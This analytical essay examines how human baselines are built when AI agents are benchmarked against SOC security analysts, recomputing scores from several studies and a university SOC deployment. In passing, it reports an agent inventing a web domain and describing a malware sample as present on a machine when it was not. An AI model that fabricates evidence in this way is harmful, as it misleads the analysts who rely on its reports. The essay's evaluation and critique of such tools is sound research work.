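To combine detection and rejection in one number, Begimher and colleagues use an F3 score, which is meant to give detection nine times the weight of rejection. If d is the detection rate and r is the rejection rate, their printed formula comes to

F3 = 10dr / (9d + r)

For the agent this is

10 × 0.971 × 0.734 / (9 × 0.971 + 0.734) = 7.127 / 9.473 ≈ 0.75

They report 0.942. The standard form of the score has the nine on the other rate:

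F3 = 10dr / (9r + d)

10 × 0.971 × 0.734 / (9 × 0.734 + 0.971) = 7.127 / 7.577 ≈ 0.94

| | Detection | Rejection | Formula as printed | Standard formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 97.1% | 73.4% | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.942 |
| Analysts, bottom of range | 85% | 70% | 0.71 | 0.83 | – |
| Analysts, middle of range | 87.5% | 75% | 0.76 | 0.86 | about 0.86 |
| Analysts, top of range | 90% | 80% | 0.81 | 0.89 | – |

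The reported scores evidently come from the standard formula, and the printed formula has the two rates swapped in the denominator. The printed formula would give rejection most of the weight and make the agent look like a typical analyst. Under the standard formula, the agent scores above the whole human range. Using the lower rejection rate of 68.6% would only reduce its score to 0.93.

The heavy weight on detection largely explains these scores. An agent that caught every attack but escalated half of all harmless alerts would score 0.91, which is also above the best human figure. Begimher and colleagues say the weighting is justified because a missed attack can let an intruder stay in the system, while a false alarm only wastes time. They add that an agent that dismisses a real attack has more likely reasoned superficially or made something up, whereas one that raises a false alarm is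 usually being cautious.

This score doesn't account for the number of harmless alerts, which affects how much time false alarms waste. An ordinary F score combines detection with precision, the share of flagged cases that are attacks. Unlike the rejection rate, precision falls as attacks become rarer. On the benchmark, where 60% of cases are attacks, about 84% of the cases the agent flags are attacks. In a queue with 1% attacks, an agent with the same detection and rejection rates would still have an F3 score of 0.94, but fewer than 4% of the cases it flagged would be attacks.

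The tier-two analysts supposedly escalate 20–30% of harmless alerts, but even the Eindhoven interns' rate of 5% would overwhelm a team like the one in Illinois. If the tier-two figures are accurate, they presumably describe a small set of alerts that someone had already selected as suspicious.

### Benchmarks that people did not attempt

ALERT-BENCH has no human score, because the study by Tsegai and colleagues involved no human subjects. They tested five common ways of organising an agent, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. These agents missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. The researchers then designed an agent, AIDA, in which one component proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. It remains unknown whether AIDA is better than a tier-one analyst. The Eindhoven interns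 missed between 11% and 34% of planted attacks, depending on their training, but these rates aren't directly comparable with AIDA's because the attacks and evidence were different.

A human baseline on this sample would also need careful design. Two detection rules, both for failed web requests, raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. Someone who escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed everything else would catch 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms. That shortcut would get an F1 score, which weights precision and detection equally, of 0.99, compared with AIDA's 0.958.

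The agents investigated each alert separately, so they couldn't learn the shortcut from earlier alerts. An analyst working through hundreds of these alerts might well notice it, and researchers would have to decide whether to allow its use. Learning which rules are reliable is a normal part of an analyst's job, but here an analyst who had stopped investigating could still get a near-perfect score.

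*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents SIABench, a benchmark explicitly aimed at the level of a junior analyst. Its 25 investigations, with 229 questions, come from websites that train security staff. The answers come from published solutions, which the researchers checked against the evidence files. The benchmark also has 135 alerts to triage. Their labels come from existing recordings of network traffic, and an alert counts as true only if all the traffic it matches is malicious.

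In a validation study, fourteen security professionals and researchers rated nine questions that had been reworded to remove hints, but they didn't solve any cases. For example, a question asking which address was responsible for a port scan became one asking whether there was any evidence of a scan and, if so, where it came from. Participants saw both versions, along with an explanation of the bias in the original, and rated on a four-point scale whether the change made the question more realistic. They also rated seven labels for the attacker's tactics. Average ratings were between 3.2 and 3.5.

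This supports the wording of the questions, though showing people the intended improvement and the reason for it encourages them to agree, much as a visible label does. It can't show what a junior analyst would score. The best of the 11 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, answered every question correctly in only eight of the 25 investigations, and a junior analyst might do better or worse. Scores from people who used the training websites would not settle this, because they had the easier questions with the hints left in.

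### Labels that rest on expert judgement alone

For some tasks, a staged attack can't supply the correct answers. One such task is identifying an attacker's techniques from a published account of the attack, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques. *CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stronger labelling process for this task than the one for SIR-Bench. Two annotators labelled each of 150 reports without seeing each other's answers. A third settled their disagreements and had to cite the catalogue's definition for each decision. None of the annotators had helped to develop the software under test.

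Kappa was 0.76 before the third annotator was involved. Annotators usually disagreed about sentences that described two actions at once, implied a technique without naming it, or made the attacker's aim clear but not the method. The researchers also corrected part of an older dataset. Kappa there was 0.74, but that covers only the cases that went to adjudication, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.76.

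Cheng and colleagues also report an F1 of 81.2% for one annotator scored against the other, and 87.4% for the software scored against the final answer key. This gap doesn't show that the software did better, because the first figure is averaged over techniques and the second over reports. Averaging the software's scores over techniques, using the paper's breakdown by how often each technique occurs, gives about 81%, the same as for the annotators.

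The software also had an easier target because it was scored against the final key, while the annotators' figure measures how well they matched each other. If two annotators each assign 100 labels, with 81 in common, and the third annotator accepts half of the remaining labels from each, the key contains 100 labels and each annotator has about 90 of them. By this rough estimate, an annotator would score about 90% against the key, well above the software on the same kind of average.

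Agreement can also look higher than it is if the calculation leaves out items that one person missed. In *CTI-HAL*, Della Penna, Natella and colleagues (2025) had two annotators mark passages in attack reports and assign a technique to each. For the reports about one hacking group, APT29, agreement was 0.70 (Krippendorff's alpha), calculated only on passages that both annotators had marked.

In the worked example, one annotator marked 22 passages and the other marked 19. Depending on how closely the text had to match, they shared nine to 12 passages and gave the same technique for six to nine of those. Even with the loosest matching, they marked 29 different passages between them and agreed on both the passage and the technique for nine, or 31%. The comparable figure for findings in SIR-Bench was 81%.

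This is a single report, and the annotators may have marked different sentences about the same technique. But they had to decide for themselves what was worth noting, as an analyst does when investigating an incident, whereas the engineers who labelled SIR-Bench started from a draft list.

Another approach is to average experts' ratings instead of settling their disagreements. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* describes MESSALA, software that uses a language model to judge the quality of SOC analysts' written reports. Five practitioners rated reports using a checklist, giving each item one to five points, and about three of them rated each report. They could not see each other's scores and did not rate reports from environments they were responsible for. The reference score was the average of their ratings.

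Averaging hides which cases were ambiguous, because ratings of 1, 3 and 5 give the same reference score as three ratings of 3. The paper gives no agreement statistic for these ratings. In an earlier test of the checklist on ten real reports, two experienced raters agreed on whether an item was satisfied for just over 60% of the items. The researchers then reworded the items on which the two had differed substantially.

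With three OpenAI models, MESSALA's scores had a correlation of between 0.60 and 0.66 with the practitioners' averages. Whether that matches a human rater depends on how well the practitioners' ratings correlate with each other. If the correlation between any two practitioners is ρ, the correlation between one practitioner and the average of three others is

ρ√3 / √(1 + 2ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, this comes to 0.61, and MESSALA does about as well as another practitioner would. If ρ is 0.7, it comes to 0.78, and MESSALA does clearly worse. The practitioners' individual ratings would show which value of ρ is closer to the truth, but the paper reports only how MESSALA compares with their averages.

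## Recruiting analysts for a baseline: expertise, tools and time limits

Most agent benchmarks lack a human score. To get one, researchers have to recruit analysts to take the test. Decisions about pay, tools or time can raise or lower that score even when the analysts' skill is the same. The best examples come from trials that randomly assign people to work with or without an AI assistant. These trials measure what the assistant adds, but their unaided groups are also among the largest published samples of people doing SOC work.

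### Who takes part

Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, report two trials of Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security staff. One had 149 novices, whom Microsoft paid at rates for basic IT skills. The other had 147 professionals who provide security services to large companies through a staffing agency. The participants investigated simulated attacks in Microsoft's Defender product, and half of them had Copilot. They answered multiple-choice questions together worth 15 points and wrote an incident summary, which a language model checked for 15 key facts.

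| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, questions (out of 15) | 9.07 | 9.74 |
| Novices, questions (out of 15) | 7.15 | 9.67 |
| Professionals, key facts in summary (out of 15) | 4.67 | 6.95 |
| Novices, key facts in summary (out of 15) | 5.89 | 10.61 |

Unaided professionals scored about two points higher than unaided novices on the questions. Recruiting novices instead of analysts therefore lowers the human score, and an agent that scored 8 would look better than people in a trial with novices but worse in a trial with professionals.

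Novices, however, included more of the key facts in their summaries than professionals did. Professionals may write only what a colleague needs to know, and scoring against a checklist of facts does not reward brevity. Edelman and colleagues also did not ask the language model to look for unsupported claims, so writing more could only raise the score.

Job titles are a rough guide to skill. Only nine of the 147 professionals were at the lowest of four analyst levels, and 110 had at least five years' experience, so their average would be a poor standard for testing a claim that an agent matches a tier-one analyst. But more experience doesn't always mean a higher score. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested 167 outside analysts on emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Having less than a year's experience was associated with catching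 8–9 percentage points more of the malicious emails. Bono suggests this is probably because junior analysts spend more of their working day on such emails.

Experts can also differ widely in performance. Lin and colleagues (December 2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals look for weaknesses in a university's network. An AI agent in the same test outscored nine of them and scored below the tenth. Attacking a network is a different job from judging alerts, but the result of a SOC baseline with one or two experts could also depend on which experts agreed to take part.

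### Tools, local knowledge and help from AI

Edelman and colleagues note that security professionals routinely use dozens of tools and that the trial gave participants "none of their standard tools". Participants had only Defender, and those in the Copilot group also had Copilot. Bono's participants worked from folders of screenshots, text files and harmless copies of attachments, and were not allowed to visit the links in the emails. Restrictions like these lower the human score. They may be unavoidable when the emails are real and some are dangerous, but they give an agent that can run its own searches an advantage unrelated to judgement.

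Research on AI systems that answer questions about images shows more clearly how much display and tools can matter. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested people on questions from ten published benchmarks. For one that requires spotting small details in large pictures, the published human score was 99%, but their participants scored 61% at best, even with fewer answers to choose from. Kang and colleagues suggest that some details were too small to see on a fixed-size screen. The comparison is approximate because the two groups did not answer exactly the same questions.

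Analysts also score lower when they don't know the organisation. An outside analyst can't know that a certain server runs the vulnerability scanner, so researchers should give people and agents the same asset list and network description. That makes the comparison fair, but the baseline may still understate how well the organisation's own analysts would do, because they know things that nobody has written down.

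Copilot improved the professionals' results on the questions by 7% and the novices' by 35%, and the two groups did about equally well when both used it. If participants in an unsupervised online study secretly use a chatbot, the human baseline will be too high, probably by more for novices. Heavy AI use could also hide differences in skill.

Whether analysts in the baseline should be allowed to use AI depends on what the comparison is meant to show. A ban makes sense for testing whether an agent matches an unaided person. But a SOC whose analysts already use an AI assistant needs to know whether an agent would outperform them as they work now, and a ban would set that baseline too low.

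### Time limits

People usually make more mistakes when they hurry, so a short time limit lowers the human score. The 30 minutes that Moosmann and colleagues allowed may have had this effect.

A time limit can also reverse a comparison with AI. Kang and colleagues compared one set of answers from 20 AI models with the answers of people who viewed the same images under different conditions. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 67% right, and 13 of the models did better. People who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked got 81% right, and only six models did better.

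Suppose analysts correctly judge 75% of cases when given five minutes per case, 85% when given fifteen and 92% when given an hour, while an agent takes two minutes per case and gets 84% right. The agent is well ahead of analysts who have five minutes, about level with those who have fifteen, and clearly behind those who have an hour.

Giving people and agents the same time limit is fair if the question is what a SOC will have found by the time it must act, since an intruder won't wait longer for a human investigator. It is unfair as a test of judgement, because an agent can run many searches while a person is typing one, so the limit constrains only the person. Researchers can also handicap the agent, for example by allowing it only ten searches while the analyst may make as many as time allows.

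A better approach is to let both analysts and agents finish, record how long they took, and report accuracy at several cut-off times. The cost of each investigation is also worth reporting, since a SOC could run an agent several times for the price of an analyst's hour.

Completion times can mislead when people give up. The novices with Copilot estimated that it had saved them 38 minutes, but the novices without it finished only five minutes later on average. Edelman and colleagues think many in the unaided group had guessed or left questions blank, which takes little time. They used the relationship between time and accuracy in the unaided group to estimate how long that group would have needed to be as accurate as the Copilot users. By this method, Copilot made novices 26% faster and professionals 23% faster.

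The adjustment is reasonable, but it relies on comparing different people. An analyst who spends longer and scores higher may be more careful than the others, so the comparison doesn't show how much a careless or less skilled analyst would gain from extra time. The estimated savings depend on the assumption that such an analyst would gain as much as the comparison suggests.

### Pay and scoring

Bono paid participants for both speed and accuracy. Each person judged 25 emails, five of them malicious, and got one percentile rank for speed and another for accuracy. Bono multiplied the two ranks and based pay on the product, from $85 for the top tenth down to $35 for anyone outside the top 30% who had made an honest effort. Someone at the 90th percentile for speed and the 50th for accuracy gets the same product, 0.45, as someone with those ranks reversed. Paying this way probably lowers accuracy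 compared with paying for correct answers alone, though it may be closer to the conditions in a busy SOC.

In the accuracy score, a malicious email was worth four points to an analyst who recognised it, while a harmless one was worth a single point. If an analyst thinks an email has probability p of being malicious, calling it malicious earns 4p points on average and calling it harmless earns 1 − p. Calling it malicious is better whenever

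4p > 1 − p, which means p > 0.2

So the best strategy was to flag an email even if it was probably harmless. The unaided analysts caught 79% of malicious emails, but only 42% of the emails they flagged were malicious. Bono sensibly chose these weights because missing an attack is worse than raising a false alarm. But the pay scheme partly explains the low precision, so it would be unfair to the analysts to compare it with that of an agent with no such incentive.

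The human baseline also depends on which participants researchers exclude. Bono excluded 13 participants who scored below 40%, and Edelman and colleagues excluded anyone who did worse than random guessing. This removes people who only wanted the fee, but it can also remove honest participants who did badly, which raises the human score. Adding four people with 30% accuracy to a group of 52 who average 70% would lower the group's average by about three points. Researchers who exclude failed human attempts should also say whether they exclude runs in which the agent crashed or produced nonsense.

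Unfinished work can have a similar effect. In the novices' trial, the unaided group's averages on the three sets of questions add up to 8.45, but the group's reported overall average is 7.15, probably because people who skipped a set were counted in the overall average but not in the average for that set. The difference of 1.3 points is more than half the gap between unaided novices and professionals.

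### The Cloud Security Alliance trial

*Beyond the Hype* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) describes the trial closest to SOC investigation, a test of an agent sold by the company Dropzone AI. The Alliance is a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security. According to its press release (2025), 148 people with varying levels of SOC and incident-response experience were randomly assigned to work with or without the agent.

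Everyone investigated the same two alerts, which had supposedly already been escalated. One concerned unauthorised access to files stored on Amazon's cloud service. The other concerned failed logins to Microsoft Entra, which manages user accounts, and suggested that somebody was trying stolen passwords. The manual group used Microsoft Sentinel and GuardDuty, a monitoring product from Amazon. The Alliance scored the answers against "ideal responses" that experts had written to represent a thorough investigation.

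Published accounts give conflicting accuracy results. The press release gives only the gains. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* and Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* give scores for both groups, and the gaps in this table are calculated from those scores.

| Account | First alert | Second alert |
|---|---|---|
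| Press release | 22% gain | 29% gain |
| Virtualization Review | 97% against 86%, a gap of 11 points | 85% against 81%, a gap of 4 points |
| Dropzone AI | 97% against 68%, a gap of 29 points | 85% against 63%, a gap of 22 points |

The scores Dropzone reports match the advertised gains if those gains are in percentage points and the press release swapped the two alerts. The scores Virtualization Review reports don't match in either order, whether the gains are percentage points or percentages of the manual score. The manual group therefore most likely scored 68% and 63%.

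The source of the higher manual scores is less clear. *Beyond the Hype*, Dropzone AI's download page for the study, describes the gain as accuracy "in identifying required actions", so the study may have measured accuracy in more than one way. The discrepancy could also be an error, since both manual scores differ by exactly 18 points while the assisted scores are identical.

Whichever scores are right, the vendor's description of the gain is confusing. Dropzone AI wrote in a blog post about the study that assisted analysts were "22–29% more likely to reach the correct conclusion", but 22 and 29 are the differences in percentage points. Going from 68% to 97% would make a correct answer 43% more likely, and going from 63% to 85% would make it 35% more likely.

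The conflict affects any human baseline taken from this study. An agent that got 75% right on the second alert would beat the manual group if that group scored 63%, but lose to it if the group scored 81%. The conflict also affects whether the results clearly show that the assistant helped. If each answer was marked either right or wrong and each group had 74 people, a 4-point gap could easily be due to chance, but a 22-point gap is unlikely to be.

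The even split is a guess, because neither the press release nor Dropzone's articles give the group sizes. Dropzone says that 94% of the assisted group came to view AI more favourably, 88% chose the word "helpful" and 6% chose "overwhelming". In a group of 74, no whole number of people rounds to 94% or 6%. All three percentages are possible with 17, 34 or 68 people, so the groups may have been uneven, or some members may not have answered.

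Dropzone also had an interest in the outcome. The Alliance says that Dropzone, a corporate member, supported the project but had no influence on its content, and that the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. Dropzone's later article says that the company commissioned the study, while its 2025 press release calls the study "independent". Microsoft (2026) also describes randomised studies of its phishing agent as "independent", although Bono, who reported the 77% accuracy gain it quotes, works at Microsoft.

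Randomisation protects against putting better analysts in one group, but not against choosing tasks that suit the product. Edelman and colleagues say that their tasks were closely linked to what Copilot can do. An unaided group may score lower on such tasks than it would on a typical day's work.

The Alliance also looked for signs of fatigue. Between the first alert and the second, completeness on a seven-point checklist fell by 29% in the manual group and 16% in the assisted group. The manual group's reports were also about a quarter shorter. Fatigue may explain these drops, but the second alert was also different and may have needed less explanation. Tired analysts probably do write less, and a long test should lower the human score.

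The groups had also worked for different lengths of time, since the first alert took the manual group 105 minutes on average and the assisted group 58. The manual session lasted only about three hours, so the study provides little evidence about the last hours of a long shift. A study could separate fatigue from alert difficulty by giving half the participants the alerts in the opposite order.

### Why assisted analysts don't stand in for the agent

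A trial that compares people with and without an agent measures what the agent adds to their work, not how well it would do alone. If assisted analysts get 97% of cases right, the agent may have been right 90% of the time, with people catching most of its mistakes, or 99% of the time, with people overruling some of its correct answers.

Bono's trial has evidence of both effects. The agent made no mistakes on the original 93 emails, but Microsoft had measured its precision and detection rate at about 80% on larger samples, so Bono altered some of its verdicts to match those rates. Each queue then contained four malicious emails that the agent had identified and one that it appeared to have called harmless.

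Assisted analysts wrongly rejected 12% of the agent's correct "malicious" verdicts. When the agent had called a malicious email harmless, they missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for unaided analysts. The agent's mistakes misled many analysts, but assisted analysts still caught more than half of the attacks it missed.

These figures allow a comparison of four ways of working:

| Who decides | Malicious emails caught |
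|---|---|
| Unaided analysts | 79% |
| Agent alone | 80% (set by the researcher) |
| Analysts who review only what the agent flags | 0.8 × 88% = 70% |
| Analysts who review everything with the agent's advice | 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 54% = 81% |

Three of the results are nearly equal but come from different mistakes. The third row shows the product's normal setup, which has the lowest detection rate because an attack gets through if either the agent or the analyst misses it. The nine-point gap between this setup and unaided analysts shrinks to four points after adjusting for experience, and is not statistically significant.

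In return for that possible loss, analysts have far fewer emails to read. In Bono's main result, assisted analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. He attributes 83% of the gain to hiding the emails that the agent classifies as harmless. The 6.5-fold gain assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. If the agent is right 80% of the time and 20% of the queue is malicious, the gain is about threefold. Either gain may be a good reason to buy the agent, but neither shows that its judgement equals an analyst's.

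Showing that would require a third set of results, from the agent working alone on the same cases, scored by graders who don't know who wrote each answer. The Alliance had suitable cases and a scoring guide, but its published comparison covers only assisted and manual analysts.

### How many analysts and cases

Small differences in accuracy take a surprisingly large study to detect. Suppose one group is right 85% of the time and another 90%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and accept a 5% risk of announcing one that doesn't exist (the significance level). If every judgement is independent, the number needed in each group is

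n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and p̄ is their average. Here

n = [1.96 × 0.468 + 0.842 × 0.466]² / 0.05² ≈ 690

That would be 690 analysts judging one case each. Having each analyst judge several cases is cheaper, but a good analyst tends to be right on most of them and a weak one wrong on more, so each further case adds less information. If each analyst judges m cases and the correlation between one analyst's results is ρ, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of

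1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each analyst judges 20 cases and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The study then needs about 2,000 judgements per group, or 100 analysts. Each group's work would take more than 300 hours at the Eindhoven interns' median of 10 minutes per alert, and roughly 3,000 hours at the Alliance's average of about 90 minutes for an escalated alert. This helps explain why nobody seems to have done such a study.

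Comparing people and an agent on the same cases can reduce the number of judgements needed if they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose the analyst is right 85% of the time, the agent is right 90% of the time, and both are wrong on the same 8% of cases. Then one is right and the other wrong on only 9% of cases, and about 280 paired judgements are enough to detect the difference in accuracy. If their errors were independent, pairing would hardly reduce the number.

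The number of cases matters as well as the number of people. The Alliance's study had 148 participants but only two alerts. If average human accuracy varies between alerts with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the choice of two alerts alone leaves a standard error of 15/√2, or about 11 points, however many people take part. With 50 alerts, the standard error falls to about 2 points. A study of many people on two alerts can show whether an assistant helps with those alerts, but it gives only a rough estimate of how accurate analysts are in general.

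A small study can miss a real difference between analysts and an agent. If ten analysts and an agent get similar scores on 20 cases, the agent could still be several points worse. To claim that the agent is "as good as" the analysts, a study needs a stated margin, such as no more than five points worse, and enough data to rule out that the agent is worse by more than that.

### What researchers report about their human scores

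Readers can judge these choices only if researchers describe them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They say it would be relatively easy to extend to cybersecurity. For a human baseline, they ask researchers to report:

- who the participants were and how the researchers recruited them
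- how the participants scored and how their test differed from the AI system's
- how the researchers elicited the human performance

Instructions, pay and time limits would all come under the last item. McCaslin and colleagues ask researchers without a human baseline to explain why one wasn't appropriate or feasible and to offer another point of comparison. If people grade the answers, researchers are also asked to report how often the graders agreed.

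The nearest field with a systematic count of how papers report human baselines is research on answering questions about images. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks in this field, and 52 had no human baseline. Of the other 49, 28 didn't say how many people took part, only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that nobody can reconstruct the original tests from the papers, however careful they may have been.

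Bono does comparatively well against McCaslin and colleagues' list, reporting the participants' experience, pay, instructions and evidence, as well as the exclusions, but his table of times has the wrong units. It gives unaided analysts 1.9 seconds for a malicious email, 2.4 for a harmless one and 56.9 for the average email, which is impossible. The numbers would make sense if the first two were minutes per email and the last were minutes for all 25. On that reading, unaided analysts spent a little over two minutes on each email, a useful figure for anyone who wants to set the same limit for an agent.

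## Agreement between agents and analysts in working SOCs

Analysts in a working SOC usually read the agent's answer before deciding whether to accept it, so some of their agreement may come from the agent's influence. In a controlled trial, researchers can avoid this by hiding the agent's answer from the people they compare it with.

### A university SOC and its 108 tickets

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal et al., 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in the SOC of a large university. Two doctoral students joined as tier-one analysts and built an agent for their colleagues. The agent looks up suspicious addresses, searches the SOC's logs, identifies the device involved, and then drafts a closing report with a verdict and a recommended action. It ran on small language models on one machine inside the SOC, so the study is weak evidence about what a stronger agent would do.

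During the last four months, six analysts with at least half a year in the SOC used the agent to close 108 tickets. Three of the analysts closed 100 of the tickets. Analysts reused the agent's text on 98 tickets (91%), filed the same verdict as the agent on 72 (67%) and kept its recommended action on 74 (69%).

The first figure includes every ticket where analysts kept any of the agent's text. They used the text almost verbatim on only 35 tickets. The figure for recommended actions is also generous, because it includes 38 drafts that called the alert benign and recommended nothing, so there was nothing to delete. On the other 70 drafts, analysts kept the recommendation 36 times, or about half. Whenever they overrode it, they recommended no action.

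Analysts who deleted the agent's recommendation still reused nearly as much of its draft as those who kept the recommendation. They trusted the agent more to collect evidence than to interpret it.

### Where the verdicts differed

The counts that Banstola and colleagues report give this table of verdicts:

| Agent's draft | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious | Total |
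|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 71 | 13 | 24 | 108 |

Most of the disagreement is in the middle row, the 40 drafts marked uncertain. Analysts closed 26 of them as benign, and 15 of those 26 came from a single detection rule. The rule detects Cloudflare tunnels, which make a computer on a private network reachable from the internet. Attackers use them to control malware, but students also use them for their own projects. The analysts knew that tunnels were common on this network, but the agent had no tool for finding this out.

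A sentence in the agent's instructions could have given it that knowledge. If the agent had called those 15 alerts benign, it would have matched the analysts on 81% of tickets instead of 67%. But even if most tunnels are harmless, a particular one may not be. The alerts include an instruction for the SOC to confirm that the traffic is legitimate, and on one ticket an analyst told the agent to "change the report to block trycloudflare", so some staff may not have considered tunnels harmless.

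In seven cases the agent's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. Banstola and colleagues count one of these as a clear error by the agent. A Windows machine had contacted a public service that returns the caller's internet address. Some password-stealing malware also contacts such services, and the alert linked to a sample of that malware as background reading. The agent reported the sample as though it were on the machine.

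They consider the other six judgement calls. Five depended on how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation when a detection rule flags the traffic as malicious. In four of those five, the firewall had already dropped the traffic, which came from Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud addresses and matched patterns of traffic used to control malware.

### Blocked attacks closed as benign

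The analysts had good reason to close those four tickets, since the traffic never got through and a tier-one analyst can do little about an outsider whose attempt failed. But "benign" is a doubtful description, because blocking an attack doesn't make the sender harmless. A clean reputation is also weak evidence that a cloud address is harmless, since an attacker can rent one and abandon it before anyone reports it.

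Yang and colleagues would call such an event an attack attempt, and Expel's analysts would record it as a failed attack. If the only labels are benign, uncertain and malicious, one analyst may choose based on whether somebody attacked and another based on whether anything needs to be done.

The agent's label is better only if the rule had matched real attack traffic, and rules can also match harmless traffic. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou) describes an earlier alert at a university SOC for a database attack supposedly disguised with a "REVERSE" function. The agent called the alert malicious because of the rule and reports of the sender's bad reputation. When an analyst told it to check the content of the traffic, it found a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in the file name. For the four blocked connections, too, the content of the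 traffic would be better evidence than the sender's reputation.

Based on the published facts, the analysts were probably right to take no action, but the agent's verdict was probably more accurate. The analysts don't seem to have had a fixed rule for such cases. On two other tickets, they kept the "malicious" verdict and deleted only the recommended action, because the user's account was already disabled or the traffic was already dropped.

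### Calculating kappa for the university SOC

Cohen's kappa for the table is

pₒ = 72 / 108 ≈ 0.667

pₑ = (38 × 71 + 40 × 13 + 30 × 24) / 108² ≈ 0.338

κ = (0.667 − 0.338) / (1 − 0.338) ≈ 0.50

Agreement is low partly because the agent marked 40 tickets "uncertain" and the analysts only 13. Given how often each side used each category, they could have matched on at most 75 tickets, which would give a kappa of 0.54, so at least 33 of the 36 mismatches were unavoidable.

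Small changes in how to count the verdicts move the result a long way:

| Change | Kappa |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Combine "uncertain" with "benign" | 0.75 |
| Combine "uncertain" with "malicious" | 0.44 |
| Agent calls the 15 tunnel alerts benign | 0.67 |
| Analysts call the four blocked attacks malicious | 0.55 |

The 0.50 and the alpha of 0.51 among the 12 analysts in the exercise by Moosmann and colleagues don't show that the agent agrees with analysts about as well as they agree with each other, because the two figures were measured under different conditions. The 12 analysts had to choose between two verdicts, which hid any doubts they had, while the agent could say it was uncertain and did so on more than a third of tickets. Nobody knows how it would have divided those tickets if forced to choose. The 12 analysts also worked alone on six cases that researchers had picked, whereas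 the university's analysts chose their own tickets and had the agent's report in front of them.

The 0.50 is imprecise even for this one SOC, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.36 to 0.63. That interval assumes the tickets are independent, which is doubtful because so many came from one rule. Banstola and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.965, but it measures how consistently two researchers coded what happened on each ticket, not agreement between the agent and the analysts.

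### Anchoring on the agent's draft

When the agent drafted a benign verdict, analysts closed the case as benign all 38 times. The agent may have been right every time, or analysts may have checked less carefully after reading "benign" and closed a few real attacks. The table would look the same either way. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent label an attack harmless were much more likely to miss it than analysts working without the agent.

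Medical experts have shown a similar tendency. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI system's advice and could revise their answer. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the advice 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

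Those 38 are about 7% of the 560 assessments, but that figure understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 include cases where the advice was right. The experts had also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas the university's analysts had the draft from the start, which probably makes anchoring stronger.

Agreement also depends on effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. In the university SOC, analysts could paste in the draft if they agreed, but had to rewrite at least part of it if they disagreed.

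A simple formula shows how much anchoring could matter. Suppose an analyst who had not seen the draft would agree with the agent on a share *b* of tickets, and that seeing it changes the analyst's mind on a share *s* of the rest. The observed agreement is then

b + (1 − b)s

The observed 67% agreement corresponds to 63% without anchoring if *s* is 10%, and to 56% if *s* is 25%. The study's data don't establish which value of *s* is closer to the truth, because nobody recorded what the analysts thought before they read the draft.

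Banstola and colleagues argue that their analysts stayed vigilant, and some evidence supports this. The analysts rejected a third of the verdicts, and one caught an invented web domain by asking the agent where it came from. But the researchers could count only the errors that somebody noticed.

Analysts also decided which tickets to bring to the agent. They may have picked ones they expected it to handle well, which would raise agreement. They could rewrite its instructions too, and the agent handled 55 of the 108 tickets under instructions an analyst had written. Letting analysts do this is a sensible way to fit an agent to a SOC, but it means they helped shape the drafts they were judging.

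Finally, no one rechecked the analysts' verdicts, so we can't tell who was right when the agent and analyst disagreed, or whether both were wrong when they agreed. Banstola and colleagues say that these analysts were not independent evaluators of accuracy, and suggest hiring others to redo some of the tickets.

### Measured times and remembered times

The agent's software recorded how long each ticket took from loading to closing. No system recorded when an analyst started a ticket without the agent, so before the analysts began using the agent, the researchers asked them to estimate their manual times.

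| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the agent | Own estimate of manual time | Own estimate of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes | Half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a novel ticket | About 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine ticket, 20–30 for a complex one | 10 minutes per ticket |

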